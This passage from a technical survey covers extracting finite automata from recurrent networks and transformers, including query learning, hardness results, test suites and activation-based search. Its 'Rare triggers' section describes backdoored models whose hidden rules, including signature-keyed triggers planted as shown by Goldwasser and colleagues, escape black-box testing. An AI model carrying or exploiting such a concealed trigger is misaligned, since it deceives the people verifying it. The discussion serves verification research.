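The opposite restriction applies to a learner that cannot run the system but receives counterexamples to its proposals. Angluin first considers a learner that knows the target is a single string of $n$ bits and may propose only single strings. The teacher can always return the proposed string itself as the counterexample, which rules out one candidate, so the learner may need $2^n - 1$ queries. If the learner may also propose the empty set, the counterexample to that proposal is the target itself, as with the secret word. DFAs can represent the empty set, so proving them hard to learn requires a more elaborate family of targets.

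Angluin's family uses words made of $n$ blocks of $2n$ bits each. In each block, the target compares one bit in the first half with the bit in the same position in the second half, and it accepts the word if the two bits match in every block. The learner is not given these positions. There are $n$ choices in each block, so there are $n^n$ possible targets. Each has a DFA with at most $3n^2+2$ states.

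All targets accept a word if the two halves of every block are identical. A DFA that accepts exactly these words would need exponentially many states, because it would have to remember a whole half-block. Angluin shows that, for large enough $n$, every DFA of polynomial size makes one of two mistakes:

- It rejects a word that all the targets accept. The teacher returns this word, which rules out none of the targets.
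- It accepts a word in which the halves of every block differ in more than a quarter of their positions. The teacher answers that the target rejects this word. At most a fraction $(3/4)^n$ of the targets accept it, so the answer rules out no more than that.

For $n = 100$, $(3/4)^n$ is about one in three trillion. The teacher can continue like this for more than polynomially many rounds without contradicting itself. The proof needs no unproven assumption, but it requires the learner's hypotheses to be DFAs of polynomial size. Angluin called the counterexamples approximate fingerprints because each one nearly identifies the wrong hypothesis and gives almost no information about the target. Gavaldà (1994), in *On the Power of Equivalence Queries*, proved the converse, that polynomially many equivalence queries are enough to learn any class without approximate fingerprints.

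### Random examples and cryptography

A learner might instead have a large collection of random words labeled with the network's verdicts. Finding the smallest DFA that fits such a collection is NP-hard. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, showed that if certain problems in number theory are hard, no efficient method can use such collections to predict new verdicts for all small DFAs, even with a larger DFA or another kind of model.

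They treat an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the owner of a secret key can efficiently decrypt it. The eavesdropper can encrypt any number of messages, and each pair of ciphertext and plaintext is a labeled example of the decryption function. If she could learn that function efficiently from examples, she could read other people's messages.

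To apply this to simple models, Kearns and Valiant had to make decryption simple. They included successive squares of the ciphertext in each example, which anyone can compute, so that someone with the key only has to multiply the right ones together. A Boolean formula of polynomial size can do this multiplication, and an earlier reduction by Pitt and Warmuth extends the result to DFAs. An efficient learner for DFAs, even one that predicted only slightly better than chance, could therefore invert RSA encryption, factor a class of large numbers called Blum integers, and recognize quadratic residues (squares modulo a composite number).

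Nobody has proved that these three problems are hard, and in late 2025 Servedio still described all three as conjectured to be hard. The conjecture about factoring concerns how the running time grows with the length of the number, so factoring a number of record length would not refute it. But hardness assumptions in learning theory sometimes fail. Servedio describes one from 2014, about random constraint problems, that researchers had used to show that other classes are hard to learn. An efficient algorithm for those problems soon refuted it.

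Membership queries remove this obstacle for DFAs. Kearns and Valiant note that L* learns DFAs efficiently even if random examples replace the equivalence queries, though the result is then only approximately correct. In a parity problem, for example, the target accepts a word of $N$ bits if an odd number of the bits in certain secret positions are 1. According to *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues, 2025), a DFA with $2N+1$ states can compute this. No efficient learner can find the secret positions from limited-precision averages over random words alone, but a learner can find them with $N$ membership queries, each on a word with a single 1.

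### Typical automata

The hard cases above are deliberate constructions, and a randomly chosen automaton may be easier. Giapitzakis and colleagues mention a 2017 conjecture by Fish and Reyzin that even random DFAs are hard to learn in the PAC model. However, *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (Cheng, November 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where the words are uniformly random. The target automaton has $n$ states and a two-symbol alphabet, and each transition leads to a state chosen at random. The learner sees words of a fixed length, each labeled only as accepted or rejected. For all but a vanishing fraction of transition tables, it can predict the labels of new words of that length to any desired accuracy.

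The main difficulty is that a learner without queries cannot try two continuations from the same hidden state, because each word contains only one. It can compare the average verdicts for two continuations that follow the same recent symbols, but the earlier parts of the words may have led to different states. As the shared stretch gets longer, more pairs of runs that entered it in different states reach the same state. The pairs still in different states contribute almost the same pattern at two successive lengths, so a weighted subtraction of the two comparisons nearly cancels their contribution and leaves an estimate of how the two continuations behave from a single state.

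Cheng calls the sample size far from practical. In a basic version of the algorithm, with words of length $n$ and randomly chosen accepting states, the bound grows roughly as $n^{573722}$. The result shows that typical automata are not as hard to learn as the cryptographic ones, but L* with queries still needs far less data.

The answer also depends on what "typical" means. Giapitzakis and colleagues constructed random transition systems with $N$ states in which each symbol either swaps two states or does nothing. With an alphabet on the order of $N^3 \ln N$ symbols and words of length about $N^2 \ln N$, averages over uniformly random inputs barely distinguish these systems, even though the learner sees the final state.

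There is little reason to expect a trained network to resemble a random transition table. Prediction on random words is also a weak test for a specification. For the network with one secret ten-letter word, the rule "reject everything" is wrong on only about $7 \times 10^{-15}$ of ten-letter words, so a learner could reach this accuracy without finding the secret word.

### Counterexamples that nobody chose to mislead

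Angluin's lower bound assumes a teacher that always picks the least useful counterexample. That assumption is too pessimistic when counterexamples come from random tests or user complaints. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) studies symmetric teachers, which would choose the same counterexample if the hypothesis and the target were swapped. Such a teacher might pick a random word on which the two disagree, or the first such word in a fixed order, such as shortest first.

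When a learner must find one marked item among $N$ by proposing single items, an adversarial teacher can force $N-1$ queries. Restricting the teacher to random counterexamples reduces the expected number to a small constant. A wrong proposal and the target disagree only on the proposed item and the marked one, so a random counterexample is the marked item half the time.

Braverman and colleagues show that, in general, the expected number of equivalence queries is proportional to the Littlestone dimension of the class. This dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree of yes-or-no questions in which every possible sequence of answers fits some hypothesis. It is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of hypotheses. There are at most $n^{2n}2^n$ DFAs with $n$ states, two symbols and a fixed start state, so the dimension is at most $2n\log_2 n + n$, or 218 for 22 states. A learner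 that knows an upper bound on the number of states can therefore identify a DFA in polynomially many rounds from symmetric counterexamples alone. The bound makes the class finite, which the theorem requires.

This doesn't contradict Kearns and Valiant, because the theorem bounds the number of rounds, not computing time. Anyone with enough random examples can simulate a teacher that returns random counterexamples, by going through the examples until the hypothesis gets one wrong. A learner that was also fast would therefore break the same cryptosystems. For a network that anyone can run freely, L* already learns with $n$ equivalence queries and little computation. The theorem is more relevant to deployed systems for which error reports are the only source of information.

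### The number of states

All these bounds depend on $n$, which is unknown for a neural network and may be infinite. A small set of rules can also require a very large automaton. Suppose an agent applies the approval rule separately to 20 accounts. The automaton must track which accounts have an unused approval, so it needs $2^{20}$ states plus one for Breach, a little over a million. With 40 symbols, $kn^2$ is about $4.4 \times 10^{13}$. Someone who knew the accounts were independent could learn each one separately with 11 membership queries, but L* cannot use this structure.

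A cleverer learner might detect such structure by itself, but it would still have limits. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov showed that under the same three assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm with membership queries can predict every intersection or union of small DFAs. The same holds for constant-depth threshold circuits, which Kearns and Valiant describe as a simplified form of neural network. Being able to query a network is therefore not enough to make it learnable. L* is efficient because it assumes that a small automaton can describe the network's behavior, which is not true of networks in general.

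If that assumption is false, the learner keeps finding new states until its budget runs out. A run that stops at 5,000 states still proves that no DFA with fewer states can describe the network exactly.

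## Replacing the equivalence query with tests

L* returns the right automaton only if the teacher can confirm that a hypothesis is correct on every word. For recurrent networks in general, no algorithm can do this. In practice, the teacher therefore runs the network on a finite set of test words and accepts the hypothesis if it agrees with the network on all of them. How much of the network's behavior the automaton captures depends on which words the teacher tries.

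### Why there is no exact test

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) compares recurrent language models, which give each word a probability, with probabilistic DFAs (PDFAs), in which each state has a probability for every next symbol and for stopping. The two are equivalent if they give every word the same probability. Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that no algorithm can always decide whether they are equivalent when the network has one hidden layer, unlimited-precision numbers, and the common ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero.

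Their proof shows that an equivalence test could predict whether any program ever halts, which is impossible. The PDFA has one state and one symbol, $a$. At each step it stops with probability 1/2 and otherwise writes another $a$, so the word $a^n$ has probability $1/2^{n+1}$. The network simulates the program as it reads, storing the program's memory in the digits of a hidden value. Another hidden unit stays at 0 until the program halts and then becomes 1, which changes the output probabilities. The network is therefore equivalent to the PDFA if and only if the program never halts. No algorithm can compute the distance between a network and a PDFA under any metric either, since a distance of zero would mean that they are equivalent.

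Comparing only words of up to $m$ symbols is still EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. But this proof also uses a one-symbol alphabet, so there are only $m+1$ words to compare, and the difficulty comes from values of $m$ with many digits. For words 40 symbols long, the practical obstacle is the number of words.

If a network's probabilities over all words add up to 1, an algorithm can decide the weaker question of whether any word's probability differs between the network and the automaton by more than a threshold $c$. The algorithm lists words until each model has assigned them a total probability of at least $1-c$. No remaining word can then have a probability above $c$ in either model, so no remaining difference can exceed $c$. This works for any computable activation function, but it is of little use for long words, whose individual probabilities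 are usually far below any practical threshold.

With a cap on word length, this question is NP-hard. Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that the result extends to LSTMs and GRUs, two widely used kinds of recurrent network, and to networks with limited precision. But the output of the network in their proof does not depend on what it has read, and the hardness comes from an automaton that can follow many paths at once. L*'s hypotheses are deterministic automata, so the result does not directly apply to them.

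The undecidability result requires unlimited precision, so it does not apply to networks on real computers, but those networks still have far too many states to check one by one.

### Random sampling

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) notes that Angluin proposed replacing equivalence queries with random membership queries. The teacher draws words independently from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and compares the network's verdicts with those of the hypothesis. It returns any word on which they disagree as a counterexample, and accepts the hypothesis if it finds none.

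To see how many words are enough, suppose the hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of words from $\mathcal{D}$. The probability that $r$ random words all miss the error is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^r \leq e^{-\varepsilon r}$. The learner may make many equivalence queries, and a bad hypothesis could pass at any of them. The teacher therefore allows a failure probability of $\delta/2^i$ for the $i$-th query, so that the total stays below $\delta$ however many queries there are. Setting $e^{-\varepsilon r_i} = \delta/2^i$ and rounding up gives

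$$r_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)\right\rceil.$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the first query takes $100 \times (4.605 + 0.693)$, or about 530 tests. Each later query takes about 69 more tests than the one before, so the 22 queries that a 22-state automaton might require take about 27,700 tests in total. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by ten multiplies the number of tests by ten, but the same change to $\delta$ adds only 230 tests to each query.

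This gives a PAC guarantee that, with probability at least 99%, an automaton that the teacher accepts disagrees with the network on at most 1% of words from $\mathcal{D}$. The formula does not depend on the size of the network, and the network's language need not be regular. But the teacher must draw new words for each query, because the learner may have built the hypothesis to fit the old ones.

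Like any PAC guarantee, this one holds only for the distribution the teacher used. Suppose a network checks nesting perfectly and $\mathcal{D}$ consists of uniformly random strings of 40 brackets. Only about 0.6% of these strings are correctly nested, so an automaton that rejects every string meets the 1% standard.

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, applied PAC learning of automata to neural networks. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended this work and dealt with the problem that L* may never stop if the network's language is not regular. His version, Bounded-L*, also stops when the automaton has too many states or a membership query becomes too long. The last hypothesis has then failed its test, so the original guarantee doesn't apply. But if it disagreed with the network on only $j$ of $r$ test words, one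 can still conclude with confidence $1-\delta$ that its error is at most

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{1}{r-j}\left(\ln\binom{r}{j} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the fifth query uses 130 tests. If there is one disagreement among them, the error bound is 6.1%, and if there are five, it is 18%.

Mayr first tried the method on a network that had perfectly learned to accept the empty word and all words ending in $a$. All 100 runs returned the correct automaton. He then used a badly trained network that disagreed with its target DFA on 43% of test words. All 20 runs reached the limit of 10 states and returned six different automata with 11 to 13 states. Each automaton disagreed with the network on fewer than 5% of test words, so it described the network far better than the target DFA did. But the automaton a run returned depended on the random test words, which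 is awkward for a specification.

### The W-method

Random sampling chooses words without using the hypothesis. Conformance testing, the study of how to check a black-box system against a given automaton, uses the automaton to design the tests. No finite set of tests can show that the system matches the automaton without some assumption about the system. Vaandrager and Melse (2025) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that a system could agree with the automaton up to the length of the longest test and differ afterwards.

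The W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow developed independently in the 1970s, assumes that the system has at most $d$ more states than the hypothesis. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe how to construct the tests. The tester needs a set $C$ of words that reach every state of the hypothesis, and a set $W$ of suffixes that distinguish any two of its states. The test suite consists of every word from $C$, followed by every sequence of up to $d+1$ symbols, followed by every word from $W$:

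$$T = C \cdot \Sigma^{\leq d+1} \cdot W.$$

The middle part is meant to reach states that the hypothesis lacks, and the suffixes test which state each sequence has reached. If the assumption about $d$ is true and the network agrees with the hypothesis on all of $T$, the two agree on every word.

The access words and test suffixes that L* produces as it runs are suitable sets. For the approval agent, these are $C = \{\varepsilon, a, p\}$ and $W = \{\varepsilon, p\}$. With $d = 0$, the suite is exactly the 11 words the learner has already asked about, so it adds nothing. With $d = 1$, it has 23 words, including $aapp$, which exposes an agent that lets approvals stack.

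The suite grows to 12,287 words for $d = 10$ and about 12.6 million for $d = 20$. A hypothesis with $n$ states and $k$ symbols needs on the order of $n^2k^{d+1}$ tests, so each increase of one in $d$ multiplies the number by $k$.

Vaandrager and Melse consider it unrealistic to assume that $d$ is small, since one extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. They proved that the same tests cover many more systems than Vasilevskii and Chow had shown. Instead of limiting the number of states, they require every state of the system to be at most $d$ symbols away from one that a word in $C$ reaches. For their example, a model of a TCP server with 55 states and 13 inputs, the old guarantee with $d = 2$ covers systems with up to 57 states, while the new one includes systems with up to 9,309. The new guarantee also holds for two refinements of the W-method, Wp and HSI, but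 not for three other well-known methods (H, SPY and SPYH), for which they constructed faulty systems that pass all the tests.

It is an open question how often real faults satisfy the new assumption. Vaandrager and Melse cite experiments on an airbag controller and a speed monitor in which W-method suites found more faults than random tests, even when the faulty system had more states than the method allows. They also cite Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), who made the suites much smaller by using plausible assumptions about a system's structure. Kocsis and colleagues extended the W-method to nondeterministic automata and to automata that assign integers to words, so testers can use it on hypotheses other than DFAs. The number of tests still grows exponentially with $d$.

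### Comparing the tests on recurrent networks

*Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, 2022) applied conformance testing to recurrent networks. *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) reports a comparison of three teachers for L*. The first uses the method of Weiss and colleagues, which searches for counterexamples using the network's activations. The second draws random words and follows the PAC formula. The third, called random-W, samples from tests like those of the W-method. Each test goes to a state of the hypothesis, adds random symbols, and ends with a distinguishing suffix. Random-W gives no guarantee, but it avoids running an exponentially large suite.

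The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 units on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small regular languages over the symbols 0 and 1. Every network reached 100% accuracy on its training and validation data. Each extraction had up to 500 seconds, and the automata had the following numbers of states:

| Grammar | Activation-based search | Random words | Random-W |
|---|---|---|---|
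| Tomita 1 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| Tomita 2 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| Tomita 3 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| Tomita 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tomita 5 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| Tomita 6 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| Tomita 7 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

L* adds a state only when the network's answers require one, so the larger automata reflect real differences in the network's behavior. Two states are enough for the Tomita 1 language, but no automaton with fewer than 46 states describes the network exactly. In six of the seven cases, random-W found words that a network with a perfect validation score misclassified. The activation-based search found such words only for Tomita 6.

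A separate pair of runs on Tomita 3 shows how random-W outperforms the random teacher. Runs with both black-box teachers soon reached the correct five-state automaton for the language. The random teacher then needed 33,929 tests to find a word on which the network deviates from this automaton, while random-W needed 1,428. The random teacher needed more than 20,000 tests for each of its next two counterexamples, and its run stopped at 46 states. Random-W needed between 4 and 124 tests for each of its next six. After random-W finds one error, the enlarged hypothesis contains states near that error, and random-W can start new tests from them.

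The researchers also trained a network on nested brackets with letters in between. The random teacher, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, used words of 4 to 20 symbols, each drawn uniformly from the 26 letters and two brackets. It found two counterexamples, the second after 2,163 tests, and then accepted the hypothesis. Random-W refuted that hypothesis after 166 tests on average. A version that usually picked symbols that change the hypothesis's state, here the brackets, needed between 1 and 14 tests.

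The random teacher did so badly because it rarely generates balanced words with nested brackets. About 44% of its words are calculated to contain no brackets, roughly one in 1,300 to be balanced with at least two levels of nesting, and one in 170,000 to be balanced with at least three. Its second counterexample is balanced with at least two levels, and all six counterexamples that Muškardin lists for random-W are balanced with at least three. The PAC formula prescribes 6,685 tests for the third query, which gives about a 4% chance of drawing a balanced word with at least three levels. An automaton could be wrong on every such word and still have an error rate far below the permitted 0.1%. Muškardin warns that PAC results can create "a false sense of security" when the test distribution differs from actual use.

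The number of states is an imperfect measure of success because it reflects how many differences a teacher has found but not how often they matter. Some runs may also have stopped only because time ran out. The researchers report one representative run per experiment, so the variation between runs is unclear.

In TAYSIR, a 2023 competition in extracting simple models from networks, Muškardin's winning team extracted an 18-state automaton that was wrong on only 0.0002% of the organizers' hidden test words. Stronger tests still found many counterexamples, and learning from them made the automaton much larger. For another network, going from 200 states to 7,708 reduced the error from 0.12% to 0.075%. The small automata are good enough for predicting typical verdicts, but proving that a network never accepts a certain kind of word requires an automaton that also matches the network in the rare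 cases where the small one doesn't.

### Rare triggers

Suppose the approval agent follows its usual rule but also accepts every log that begins with 20 approvals. If the teacher tests uniformly random logs of at least 20 symbols, only one in 1,048,576 begins this way, so the ordinary three-state automaton passes 530 tests with a probability above 99.9%. The PAC guarantee holds, since the automaton is wrong on fewer than one in a million logs from this distribution. But anyone who knows the hidden rule can use it to make any number of unapproved payments.

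A 95% chance of finding a rule that applies to a fraction $q$ of test words takes about $3/q$ random tests, or about 3 million in this case. The W-method does no better. The shortest log that reveals the rule is 20 approvals followed by two payments, and the test suite does not include that log until $d = 19$, when the suite has about 6.3 million words. A tester who tried one approval and two payments, then two approvals and two payments, and so on would find the rule on the 20th test. But this depends on guessing what kind of trigger to look for, and a secret word of ten random letters has no such pattern to guess.

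An attacker can make counterexamples even harder to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) shows how to alter a classifier so that it behaves differently on inputs carrying a valid digital signature, which only someone with the secret key can efficiently produce. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient tester limited to queries can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even with access to both. This holds for any test distribution or test suite, because a teacher that efficiently found a counterexample would have forged a signature.

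The result concerns deliberately planted behavior and does not imply that ordinary training produces rules this well hidden. The construction hides the rule only from testers who cannot look inside the network, where the part that checks signatures might be visible. For some simple kinds of model, however, the researchers found ways to hide planted behavior even from people who can read all the weights.

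## Using hidden states to find counterexamples

Random tests and the W-method use only the network's verdicts. A recurrent network also has a hidden state, the vector of activations it carries from one symbol to the next. Anyone who can read these vectors can use them to look for histories that the network distinguishes but the hypothesis merges. Weiss and colleagues based their teacher for L* on this idea, adapting an older method that extracts automata from hidden states without queries.

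### Dividing the activation space

Giles, Miller and colleagues extracted complete DFAs from small recurrent networks in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992). *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) shows why this can work. They trained a network with four state neurons to reject strings with three zeros in a row, and plotted the activation vectors it produced on test strings. The vectors formed clusters. Omlin and Giles hypothesized that groups of these clusters correspond to the states of a DFA, and jumps between clusters to its transitions.

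Their algorithm divides the output range of each neuron into $q$ equal intervals, so a network with $N$ neurons has $q^N$ boxes. It starts at the initial vector, feeds the network each symbol in turn, and records which box the new vector falls into. It continues from every box it has not visited. When it returns to a known box, it records the transition and stops exploring that path. The visited boxes become the states of a DFA, which a standard procedure reduces to the smallest equivalent one.

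Different values of $q$ can give different automata from the same network. Omlin and Giles aimed for the smallest $q$ whose automaton explains the training data, which suited their goal of recovering the grammar behind those data. This choice works less well for a descriptive specification, because a simple automaton that fits the training data is likely to leave out the network's mistakes on other strings.

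Fixed boxes can also be too large or too small. If a box is too large, the network behaves differently after different vectors in it. The algorithm continues only from the first vector that reaches a box, so it wrongly treats the others as equivalent to that one. Smaller boxes avoid this error, but there are soon too many of them. With $q = 2$, the eight-neuron networks that Omlin and Giles used have 256 boxes, while a 50-neuron network has about $10^{15}$. When Weiss and colleagues tried $q = 2$ on larger networks, they could not extract a complete DFA in 1,000 seconds. The unfinished automata often had more than 60,000 states, and almost every 1,000-symbol word reached a missing transition.

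Clustering algorithms fit the regions to the vectors that actually occur. The best known is k-means, which sorts vectors into $k$ groups around $k$ centers. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested several such algorithms on 1,350 recurrent networks trained on regular languages. They knew the smallest DFA for each language, so they could check whether any cluster mixed vectors that belong to different DFA states. With eight times as many clusters as states, k-means avoided all mixing in 58% of the networks. Mean shift, another algorithm, did so in almost 99%, but it found up to 1,500 clusters among about 2,500 vectors, which is too many to simplify the network much.

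The vectors usually contain the information needed to identify the states. In 91% of the networks, a linear classifier trained on a sample of vectors labeled with their correct states could separate the states perfectly. Finding the regions without those labels is harder, and nobody has the labels for a network whose rule is unknown. The number of states is also unknown, so there is no principled way to choose $k$. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that safety-critical applications cannot rely on clustering alone.

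### Comparing the hypothesis with an abstraction

Weiss and colleagues start with a single region that covers the whole activation space, and split a region only when the network's answers show that it is too large. At each equivalence query, the teacher compares the L* hypothesis with a second automaton, the abstraction, which it builds from the current regions in the same way as Omlin and Giles. If both automata describe the network correctly, they must agree on every word. The teacher explores the two in parallel, starting with the empty word:

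1. It runs the network on the current word. If the network and the hypothesis give different verdicts, the teacher returns the word as a counterexample.
2. It looks up the region that contains the activation vector. If the region is new, the teacher labels it with the state that the hypothesis has reached, and later extends the word by each symbol of the alphabet. If the region already has this label, the teacher does not extend the word.
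3. If the region has a different label, there is a conflict. An earlier word $u$ and the current word $v$ lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis.

To resolve a conflict, the teacher finds a suffix $s$ for which the hypothesis accepts one of the words $us$ and $vs$ and rejects the other. Such a suffix exists because an L* hypothesis never contains two equivalent states. The abstraction classifies both words the same way, because $u$ and $v$ lead to the same region. So at least one of the two automata is wrong about at least one of these words, and the teacher runs the network on both to find out which.

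If the hypothesis is wrong about either word, the teacher returns that word as a counterexample. If it is right about both, the network does distinguish $u$ from $v$, so the teacher splits the region and starts the comparison again. The teacher accepts the hypothesis when no words are left to extend.

The teacher splits a region by training a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary with the widest possible margin between two groups of points. Each split adds exactly one region, however many neurons the network has. The teacher also returns the shortest counterexample available, because long ones often made the hypothesis much larger without improving its accuracy on other words.

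### When the search stops too early

Suppose a recurrent network computes the approval agent's rule, and L* has just proposed its first hypothesis, which forbids all payments. The search labels the single region with the accepting state $\varepsilon$. The word $a$ leads to the same region and the same state, so there is no conflict. The word $p$ leads to the same region but to the rejecting state, which is a conflict. The empty suffix separates the two states, so the teacher runs the network on $\varepsilon$ and $p$. The network accepts the first and rejects the second, as the hypothesis predicts, so the teacher splits the region to separate the vector for $p$ from the vectors for $\varepsilon$ and $a$.

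On the next pass, $a$ again falls in the region of $\varepsilon$, and the teacher does not extend it. The hypothesis correctly rejects $pa$ and $pp$, though these words may cause further splits. No conflict remains, so the teacher accepts an automaton that forbids all payments without ever having tried $ap$.

Weiss and colleagues knew that their method could accept small, wrong automata, so they added two safeguards. The teacher receives one accepted word and one rejected word at the start and checks them against every hypothesis. The first split is also much more aggressive than later ones, cutting the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most to give up to 1,024 regions. If $\varepsilon$ and $a$ end up in different regions, the search continues from $a$ to $ap$, which the network accepts, and returns the counterexample that L* needs. When the researchers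 later removed such safeguards, the method accepted most first hypotheses immediately, and the automata matched the networks much less well.

The method guarantees that every counterexample is real, because the teacher has run the network on it. A bad partition can slow the search down, but it cannot add unnecessary states to the extracted DFA. Acceptance does not guarantee that the hypothesis matches the network. It means only that the hypothesis agrees with an abstraction that follows one vector per region, and both can differ from the network in the same way. The method also has no PAC guarantee, because the teacher does not draw its words from a distribution.

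### Results on recurrent networks

Weiss and colleagues first trained one network on each of the seven Tomita grammars, and the method returned the correct automaton for each in less than two seconds. They then generated 54 random DFAs with 5 or 10 states, trained a network on each, and allowed 30 seconds per extraction. In 36 cases, the method accepted an automaton identical to the original DFA. Most of the other automata were good approximations. One had 155 states, compared with 10 in the original, but classified about 99.9% of test words the same way as its network. In one case, however, the teacher accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

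An extracted automaton can match the original DFA exactly and still be wrong about the network, because the network may have learned something slightly different. In Muškardin's comparison of teachers, random-W tests found such differences in several Tomita networks where the activation-based search missed them. A teacher that stops early will often return the intended automaton, since that is usually the simplest one that fits the network's behavior on short words.

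The hidden states helped more with balanced parentheses. The researchers trained two networks on strings of parentheses and letters, nested up to 11 levels deep, and gave each extraction 400 seconds. They compared their method with a teacher that tried up to 1,000 random words of each length. Fidelity here is the extracted automaton's agreement with the network on the network's training strings:

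| Network | Teacher | Fidelity | Deepest nesting handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | activation-based search | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | random words | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | activation-based search | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random words | 94.19% | 3 |

Almost every counterexample from the activation-based search let L* learn one more level of nesting. For the GRU, the search found each one within 11 seconds. The random teacher found only two counterexamples for the same network, the second after 33 seconds. But uniformly random words are a weak baseline on this language, and Muškardin's random-W tests also did much better than them without using activations.

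Near the end of the GRU extraction, the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although it had classified all of its more than 44,000 training strings correctly. The next automaton no longer described nesting up to a fixed depth. The researchers found similar errors in three networks trained on regular languages, each with perfect scores on at least 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. None of these extractions finished within 400 seconds.

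| Language the network should accept | A string it accepts by mistake | States in the last automaton | Fidelity on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple email addresses | `25.net` | 134 | close to chance |
| the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters between them | `aca11` | 118 | 100% |
| lists in the JSON data format, without nesting | `[S,,` | 441 | 100% |

The search found the counterexample `25.net`, which has no @ sign, in 1.6 seconds. The random teacher found no counterexample for this network in 400 seconds, apart from the word it received at the start. For the digit network, L* proposed exactly the intended automaton after 9.5 seconds, and the teacher searched for another 85 seconds before it found that the network accepts `aca11`. A user who stopped at the intended automaton would have had an incorrect description of the network, despite its 100% fidelity on the training strings.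 Fidelity on training strings cannot reveal such errors when the network classifies all those strings correctly.

These runs produced useful counterexamples but no usable specification for the email network. Its 134-state automaton described even ordinary addresses poorly, and L* ran out of time while processing the next counterexample. In later runs of up to 1,000 seconds on badly trained networks, equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average, while a single update of the hypothesis could take more than five minutes. Extra time improved the automata only slightly. The search for counterexamples was no longer the bottleneck, and the researchers suggest replacing L* with a more efficient learner such as TTT.

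### Transformers have no recurrent state

The parallel search relies on a property of recurrent networks. Each new vector depends only on the previous vector and the new symbol:

$$h_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_{t+1}).$$

Two histories with the same vector therefore have the same future. A transformer has no such update rule. Its attention can use every earlier symbol, so the vector at position $t$ is a function of the whole history, $h_t = f(x_1, \dots, x_t)$, and $h_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ alone do not in general determine the next vector.

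Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, nevertheless apply the method of Weiss and colleagues directly. They use the activations just before the output layer as the state. To find the state that follows a symbol, the teacher reruns the transformer on the whole extended word. The teacher resolves conflicts in the same way as before, so every counterexample is still real.

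They also extend the learner from DFAs to Moore machines, because researchers train transformers on formal languages in several ways. A network may have to predict whether a string belongs to the language, which symbols may come next, or which state of the target automaton the string leads to. Each task labels the same states differently, and the observation table contains these labels instead of yes and no.

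Adriaensen and Maene trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols from seven small regular languages, with three runs per language, and tested them on strings of 100 symbols. The extraction recovered the target automaton in 19 of the 21 runs, usually in less than a third of a second. They conclude that the method returns the correct automaton whenever the transformer has learned the language.

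It can also return the correct automaton when the transformer has not learned the language. Parity, the language of binary strings with an odd number of ones, needs only two states, but transformers are known to have difficulty learning it. The three Parity networks made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and they were right on only 45.8% of the last ten positions of the long strings. Yet in two of the three runs, the teacher accepted the exact Parity machine. The extracted machines agreed with the networks on 49.6% of those positions, about the rate expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

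Parity is a particularly bad case for a search that stops extending a word once that word reaches a known region. The Parity machine needs only two regions, and a few short words reach both. If the network is right on these words, the search can end long before it gets to strings on which the network fails. Someone who saw only the extracted machine would then conclude that the transformer counts ones correctly at any length.

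Extraction was more informative in another experiment, where the networks were trained only on strings in the language. Many regular languages have a rejecting state with no exit, like Breach in the approval example, and accepted strings never reach it. For the language of strings containing only ones, the networks' accuracy on the last ten positions of the long test strings was 0%. The extracted machines left out the rejecting state and agreed with the networks completely, so they were short, faithful descriptions of a rule that nobody intended.

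Sequence accuracy, a common measure, can miss this fault. It counts a string as rejected as soon as the network marks one symbol as invalid, so later predictions don't affect the score. Adriaensen and Maene point out that a network can therefore get a perfect score without learning the rejecting state.

### Extracting from a recurrent copy

In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) argue that a transformer has no real transitions between states, because it processes all the symbols of a string together. They therefore train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then extract a DFA from that network using Weiss and colleagues' method.

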